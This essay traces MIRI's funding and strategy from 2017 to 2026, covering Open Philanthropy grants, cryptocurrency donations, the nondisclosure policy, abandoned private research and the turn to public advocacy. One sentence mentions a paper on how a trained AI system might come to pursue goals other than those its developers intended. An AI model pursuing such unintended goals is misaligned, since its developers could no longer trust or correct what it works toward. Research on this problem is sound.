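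Logical induction was also the fifth result in the 2016 review, but only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, because it was not yet written up and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. The outside academics' poor opinion of MIRI's output therefore did not cover the result MIRI considered its most impressive, a gap that the later review filled.

Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as interested in AI safety and widely regarded as outstanding in machine learning, and said it had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's research. This matters because a grant with a small chance of a large benefit can be worth making even if experts disagree about it.

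A single favourable review is limited evidence. Open Philanthropy had already consulted four technical advisers and eight outside academics, and anyone who asks enough experts about unusual research will probably find one who is enthusiastic. It did not name the reviewer, so other donors had to trust its description. The review also concerned a result in Agent Foundations, whereas MIRI could spend the grant on the private, software-heavy research it had only just begun. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance and acknowledged that it would not generally make such a grant based on one review.

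The review also doesn't explain the size of the grant. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had given about a quarter of MIRI's $2 million budget. It now aimed to cover half, and according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend. Doubling the share and raising the assumed budget from $2 million to $2.5 million accounts for the increase from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. Open Philanthropy's worry about endorsement had directly limited the first grant, since it had chosen $500,000 for the signal that amount would send. It could therefore give much more the second time without changing its mind about the research to the same degree.

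Open Philanthropy usually avoids supplying more than half of an organisation's money because it doesn't want the organisation to depend too heavily on one funder. The increase was conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere. By October, MIRI had received a gift that made this much easier.

### The cryptocurrency gifts

On 30 May 2017 an anonymous Ethereum investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in Ether, the network's currency. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) described the donation as a surprise, and it was the largest MIRI had received.

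An earlier cryptocurrency gift had come from Jed McCaleb, the creator of the Ripple payment network, who gave MIRI about $500,000 in Ripple's currency, XRP. It made up a third of MIRI's contributions in 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, had asked McCaleb for advice on accepting XRP and learned that he was already thinking of donating some. According to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, MIRI could not easily spend so much of the currency at once. It converted some to dollars and Bitcoin, sold some to supporters and kept a significant part as an investment.

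In December 2017 MIRI's annual fundraiser brought in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice its highest target. Buterin gave the most, about $764,000 in Ether, near the end of the month. Calderon gave $367,575 in Bitcoin, and Marius van Voorden, another Bitcoin investor, gave $59,251 in cryptocurrency. Without Buterin's gift, the fundraiser would still have raised about $1.74 million and passed its highest target. Forty-two smaller donors, who gave between $5,000 and $50,000 each, contributed a total of $631,595.

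About $300,000 came from a matching challenge, in which the poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley offered to match donations to MIRI and nine other charities dollar for dollar. They ran it with Raising for Effective Giving, a group that encourages poker players to donate. Donors to MIRI had to send in a receipt to claim the match, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*. The organisers doubled the pool from $1 million to $2 million during the month, and MIRI could receive at most $300,000 of it.

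Donors reached the cap within two weeks, and later gifts to MIRI were not matched. It is hard to know how much extra money the offer brought in. Some donors would have given anyway, and because ten charities drew on one pool, a donor's receipt may have affected which charity got the players' money more than how much the players gave. Zvi Mowshowitz gave $10,000 that month without matching funds because he wanted to avoid distorting other people's decisions.

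### The price boom and the tax rules

Many cryptocurrency holders became much richer during the year. Bitcoin began 2017 at about $1,000 and had reached about $17,200 by 10 December, based on a valuation of 0.3 Bitcoin at $5,150 on the blog Putanumonit (2017). Ether rose even faster, from about $8 at the start of January to more than $700 at the end of December.

US tax law gave these holders a reason to donate coins instead of selling them and donating the cash. The IRS treats cryptocurrency as property, so someone who has held it for more than a year can usually give it to a charity, deduct its full market value from taxable income (up to a limit) and pay no tax on the gain. A wealthy donor who bought one Bitcoin for $700 in 2016 and sold it for $17,000 in December 2017 could owe about $3,900 in federal tax, leaving about $13,100 to give. If the donor gave the coin directly, the charity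 would get the full $17,000.

James Landis, a Putanumonit reader, gave one Bitcoin and mentioned this advantage. The blog also encouraged Americans to donate before 2018, because Congress was about to raise the standard deduction (the amount taxpayers can subtract without listing their expenses) and many of them would then get less tax relief for donations.

These tax rules can't explain all the giving, since MIRI's figures for foreign support indicate that the $1.01 million gift in May came from outside the United States, where other rules may have applied. The boom also made donors richer without making any particular charity more attractive, and MIRI benefited partly because some of the newly rich already cared about its work. The May donor and Buterin both gave far more in 2021, as MIRI reported in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021).

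MIRI received 66 per cent of the December total in cryptocurrency, including the poker players' match. The other 34 per cent was about $850,000, almost exactly the middle target, so the fundraiser could have put MIRI on track for its two-year growth plan without any cryptocurrency. Some of the cryptocurrency donors would presumably also have given dollars if they had owned no coins.

The figures for cryptocurrency donations in 2017 are slightly inconsistent. Sixty-six per cent of the December total is about $1.65 million, and adding the May gift gives $2.66 million. MIRI later reported that cryptocurrency made up "~42%" of its contributions in 2017, which implies about $2.46 million. The difference of about $200,000 is too large to come from rounding the percentages, and any cryptocurrency gifts in other months would make it larger. By either figure, cryptocurrency holders gave about twice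 as much as Open Philanthropy that year.

### Who recommended MIRI

A MIRI newsletter reposted by the Future of Life Institute listed five people or blogs that had recently recommended donating to MIRI: Ben Hoskin, Mowshowitz, Putanumonit, Dewey and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy. Some of their endorsements were much stronger than others.

Hoskin had reviewed the year's AI safety research and compared each group's output with its budget. He decided to donate significant sums to MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a much smaller group. He saw MIRI's work as a long shot that depended on its particular view of the strategic situation, but thought almost nobody else would do it. He also found MIRI harder to judge than the year before, because it had produced no paper as important as the one on logical induction and had published much of its new work only as forum posts. MIRI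 intended to publish even less, which was likely to make it harder still for donors to judge.

Putanumonit argued that alignment research builds on itself over time, so a burst of spending just before AGI arrives can't replace decades of work. The blogger was reasonably certain that MIRI's research was important but less certain that MIRI was the best group in the field, and offered to match readers' gifts to any legitimate organisation working on existential risk, up to 0.3 Bitcoin. Readers gave more than $35,000, including $5,000 from one who said he had never donated to an alignment group before.

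Dewey and Beckstead made their suggestions in a list of giving ideas from Open Philanthropy staff, who said readers should not take the ideas as outright recommendations. Dewey included MIRI among five options, but his own donations for the long-term future went to a fund that Beckstead managed. Beckstead thought most donors should first consider letting someone better informed choose for them. His next choice was MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute, because their track records, including their ability to attract talented people, impressed him more than they had before.

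The five endorsements in December came mostly from people who already knew MIRI well, so they were not independent judgments. Beckstead had led the investigations for both of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, Mowshowitz was friends with several of its staff, and Hoskin had been a summer fellow there and also had friends on the staff. They disclosed most of these connections, and people close to a small organisation may well understand it best.

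## What the money paid for and how the plans turned out

MIRI came close to its hiring target after the 2017 fundraiser, but it spent much more than it had told donors to expect.

| Plan | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2018 | $2.8 million | just over $3.75 million |
| Spending in 2019 | $3.5 million | around $6 million |
| New research staff by the end of 2019 | about 10 | 8, with a ninth due in February 2020 |
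| Spending in 2020 (forecast in December 2019) | $6.8 million | $7.7 million |

MIRI spent about $9.75 million over 2018 and 2019, against a forecast of $6.3 million. Fast hiring does not explain the difference, since MIRI added three researchers in 2018: Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of the programming language Haskell. (MIRI (2018) also announced Buck Shlegeris as a new hire that summer, but its review of the year leaves him out, perhaps because he had started earlier.) MIRI then lowered its expectation to between six and eight hires by the end of 2019. MIRI (2019) reported eight that December, and the ninth would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial. That is about twice the size of the 2017 team, so few people can have left.

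Unexpected gifts funded MIRI's extra spending in 2018. According to MIRI's review of that year, the largest share went to recruitment. MIRI ran eight all-expenses-paid AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops for programmers who might want to work on alignment. One participant joined MIRI full-time, four became interns, and about ten more seemed likely to join within a year. MIRI also spent about $170,000 on nine research interns, who stayed two and a half months on average. It could now offer interns more competitive wages.

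MIRI spent about another $300,000 on a new office in Berkeley. The lease on the best space available had to start on 1 November 2018, two months before MIRI could move in, and the open layout needed renovating. MIRI also raised the salaries of some staff who had been earning well below market rates.

Only one full-time hire came from the eight workshops, but by the end of 2019 MIRI typically found its new researchers this way. MIRI spent about $3.9 million more in 2019 than in 2017, or nearly $490,000 for each of the eight new researchers, though the increase also covered workshops, raises, offices and operations staff. Still, the 2017 budget had clearly allowed too little for the cost of growing. MIRI told donors in 2018 that the year had made it more confident it could turn unexpected funding into very valuable work. Much of that work was private, so donors had to rely on MIRI's own judgment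 of its value.

### Scoring the research predictions

In March 2017 Soares predicted how much progress MIRI's public research would make by the end of the year, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). His predictions matched MIRI's own scores in two of three categories, with a 3 for decision theory (how an agent should choose) and a 2 for "embedded world-models" (how a reasoner can represent an environment larger than itself). He predicted a 1 for "robust delegation", the problem of building a capable agent that people can trust with a task, but MIRI gave itself a 4, citing progress on how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does.

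Soares had not used these categories. Scott Garrabrant, who took over the predictions in 2018, merged three of the old ones into robust delegation: Vingean reflection (reasoning about agents smarter than oneself), error tolerance and value specification. The original scores look like this:

| Original category | 2016: predicted, achieved | 2017: predicted, achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
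| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Value specification | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

In both years the merged figure equals the highest of the three old ones. This hides much of the error in 2016, when Soares was wrong about all three categories but the merged version shows a prediction of 3 and a result of 4. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) warned that the new categories made the predictions look more accurate than they were. The merger makes less difference for 2017, when Soares was badly wrong only about Vingean reflection.

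A bigger problem is that MIRI graded its own work, using words like "modest" that leave plenty of room for judgement. Its records also disagree about the 2016 prediction for world-models, which is 3 in the review of 2017 but 5 in the two earlier posts.

Garrabrant's predictions for 2018 were too high in three categories. He later gave decision theory a 2 instead of the 3 he had predicted, world-models a 1 instead of a 3, and robust delegation a 1 instead of a 2. He correctly predicted a 2 for each of two new categories. More of the year's research had stayed private than he expected, and MIRI stopped registering predictions because it could not tell what it would disclose. None of these scores covered the private programme, which was MIRI's largest focus in the years after 2017.

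### Nondisclosed by default

That November, Soares (2018) explained MIRI's general policy of keeping most results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

Much of Soares's case for the new policy was that it would speed up research. MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas before considering whether those ideas might help someone build AGI. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The policy let them have an idea first and assess its danger later. Soares also thought outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's unfinished work to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity, which most scientists could skip because James Clerk Maxwell later condensed their contents into a few equations.

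Soares was less sure how dangerous the results might be. Some could resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower bounds on an answer, making computations more trustworthy but not faster. He thought MIRI should publish results like that widely. Others could resemble probability theory, which cannot classify a picture by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. He did not think anyone could reliably tell in advance which kind a new insight would be.

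This danger is greater if AGI is far away. Soares granted that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence how people built it. He favoured secrecy anyway, because MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and he did not want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. The 2018 policy was partly a precaution in case timelines were long, although MIRI had first announced that the new research would be private in a post that also said shorter timelines were more likely.

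Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, would help outside researchers less and would get less feedback from them. It would also have to manage the secrecy, and donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support. MIRI had not adopted such a policy years earlier because of these drawbacks. It now seemed workable partly because outreach mattered less to MIRI and partly because the 2017 donations had helped make money less of a constraint.

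Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) shared the post on the forum LessWrong, where researchers raised some of the same problems. One commenter, who was planning a dissertation on limiting what AI agents do, worried about duplicating insights that MIRI already had. Donald Hobson pointed out that future researchers prepare by reading MIRI's existing work, and suggested putting rough notes online once someone was confident they were safe. Ben Pace thought the policy very bad for building a field but sensible for an institute that cared only about research progress. David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent certain attacks in case they give somebody ideas.

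Soares had already told outside researchers working on the same problems that the loss of collaboration was a real drawback, and invited them to get in touch or join MIRI. The invitation was fair to established researchers but did little for the newcomers Hobson had in mind, who would not yet know enough to be useful.

Donors also complained that MIRI was hard to assess. Ben Hoskin had found it harder in 2017, before the general policy existed, and nothing Soares offered would make it easier. But Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.65 million over two years in February 2019, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, and granted about $7.7 million in 2020. Everyone else had given about $2 million in 2020 by MIRI's December update, compared with $4.6 million in 2017. Secrecy may have contributed to the fall, but MIRI also held no fundraiser in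 2020 and had no cryptocurrency boom like that of 2017.

The complaint came up again in 2024, after MIRI had moved most of its effort to public communication. A reader of MIRI's end-of-year post said it gave barely any detail about what the organization had done, and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups. A member of the communications team replied that MIRI had spent much of the year hiring and preparing projects, and that donors could reasonably wait until it made a proper appeal.

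### The private research and why MIRI gave it up

Most of what is public about the research MIRI started in 2017 comes from Soares's 2018 post. The research grew out of separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a predecessor about three years before. In the most ambitious strand, MIRI looked for a replacement for gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts millions or billions of numbers in small steps that reduce a network's errors. It works very well, but nobody chooses what the numbers end up representing. MIRI wanted a method that was just as widely applicable but transparent from the start.

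In a second line of research, MIRI tried to work out parts of thinking in a form people could inspect, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. It also ran software experiments on alignment problems that it considered deeper than those tested in earlier experiments. It wrote much of the code in Haskell and reasoned about it with type theory, a branch of logic that classifies parts of a program by the kind of data they handle.

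Soares admitted that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument, with few working demonstrations. He measured success by "deconfusion", which he described as becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. In the LessWrong discussion, Charlie Steiner doubted that any new foundation could avoid the underlying difficulty, because a system that recognises cats has to be complicated whatever its designers build it from.

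MIRI sounded less confident about its progress each year. In its review of 2018, it said progress was steady and in line with its high expectations, but also significantly slower than it would like. In December 2019, Soares said progress had been slower than expected and he was disappointed by how long he had spent clearing up his own confusions. He still thought the work was on a productive track and expected exciting results "reasonably soon". In the same post, MIRI asked donors for $1 million and said it planned to add about ten researchers by the end of 2021.

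A year later he had given up on it as MIRI's main project. MIRI (2020) quoted him as saying that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. He stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some moved to other work, and others tried to rescue the project.

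Most ambitious research fails, and MIRI had warned donors in 2017 that most of what it tried would not work. It also acknowledged the failure fairly promptly and plainly. But Soares's three possible causes have very different implications. Another group might retry a good idea that MIRI had carried out badly, but would have reason not to if the theory was flawed. Without the technical details, outsiders can't tell which applies, so they learned little from the work the donations funded.

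Some of MIRI's public work from these years had wider influence. Evan Hubinger began "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) as an intern at MIRI and wrote it with Garrabrant and three outside collaborators. The paper examines how a trained system might develop different goals from the ones its developers trained it to pursue. MIRI was extremely happy with the discussion and research that followed.

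### A bet against its own forecast

MIRI's main project was to look for an alternative to the way people train machine learning systems. It still expected an early AGI to resemble those systems, but it had cut back AAMLS, its research agenda for an AGI of that kind.

MIRI had found AAMLS less tractable than its other research, but Soares gave a more fundamental reason for the new direction. He thought that an AGI built on principles like those used in 2018 would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made such systems much more robust. On this view, there is little point in modest improvements to existing methods, however likely those methods are to produce AGI.

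The argument is coherent, but success would be hard because MIRI had to find new foundations before anyone built AGI, and developers had to adopt them. MIRI was not trying to match machine learning on computing efficiency, speed of development or ease of use, so a company racing its rivals would have had to give up a lot to switch. Soares noted that if deep learning was close to AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning. The programme therefore suited a world in which AGI was still far off and no single method dominated. In late 2026 the leading AI systems are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, as MIRI expected, but its main project did little to prepare for them.

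### The donors after the boom

Cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, and so did donations to MIRI, which totalled just over $5.1 million, 12 per cent less than in 2017. Cryptocurrency's share dropped from 42 to 23 per cent. Much of the cryptocurrency money came from a second anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave $1.02 million through a fund for Canadian donors. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*, the year-end campaign raised $951,817 from 348 donors, with only about 6 per cent coming from cryptocurrency holders and about 37 per cent from matching offers. One of these offers, a $7 million pool from Facebook and PayPal, ran out in 16 seconds, but 11 MIRI donors gave quickly enough to have $40,072 matched.

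The number of donors in that campaign had barely changed from 358 the year before, so the total fell mostly because the gifts were smaller. MIRI's ordinary supporters had stayed, and the largest cryptocurrency donors would return when prices rose.

In 2021 the anonymous investor who had given $1.01 million in Ether in 2017 gave tokens from another Ethereum project, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million. The donor limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million a year through 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available from 2025. Vitalik Buterin also gave Ether worth $4.4 million. Together the two gifts were more than three times MIRI's income in 2017, and they came the year after Soares had declared its main research programme a failure. The 2017 gifts had given MIRI a relationship with two people who were about to become much richer, and that relationship was worth more than the gifts themselves.

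### From research to public warning

MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, by then chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. The new priorities were close to a complete reversal from 2018, when Soares had insisted that MIRI was not doing outreach.

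In a footnote, one dissenter at MIRI argued that research remained its greater strength over the longer term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. A commenter on the post predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical work.

In 2025 MIRI focused on promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and its governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and $8 million in 2026. Its reserves were on track to fall to $10 million, from $16 million a year earlier, so it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million.

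Donors gave $1.8 million to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, added $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI called it its largest fundraiser ever in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), but that is true only if the matching grant counts. Without matching funds, the 2017 campaign raised about $2.2 million, from about the same number of donors. MIRI thought a weak cryptocurrency market might again have reduced giving in the 2025 fundraiser.

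Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had funded Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled, to enough to cover more than three years at its planned rate of spending. MIRI has since launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, and published memos for policymakers.

### The 2017 forecast in late 2026

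MIRI gave no probability in April 2017, so nobody can score its forecast precisely, even in 2035, but the direction of its revision looks right. Its best argument was that AGI might need fewer new ideas than people thought, given AlphaGo's success. Bourgon wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some at MIRI expected, which made it more plausible to them that AGI would need few or no further advances in algorithms. In 2026 MIRI published a memo about an internal OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry on its own. The main reason to doubt the lesson MIRI drew from AlphaGo was that Go is a game with fixed rules, and scaling has now taken AI well beyond such games.

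If anything, MIRI shortened its AGI timelines too little in 2017. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years, or around 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person expected it to take 52. In 2017, Nate Soares had put his name to a post giving a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. He now thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.
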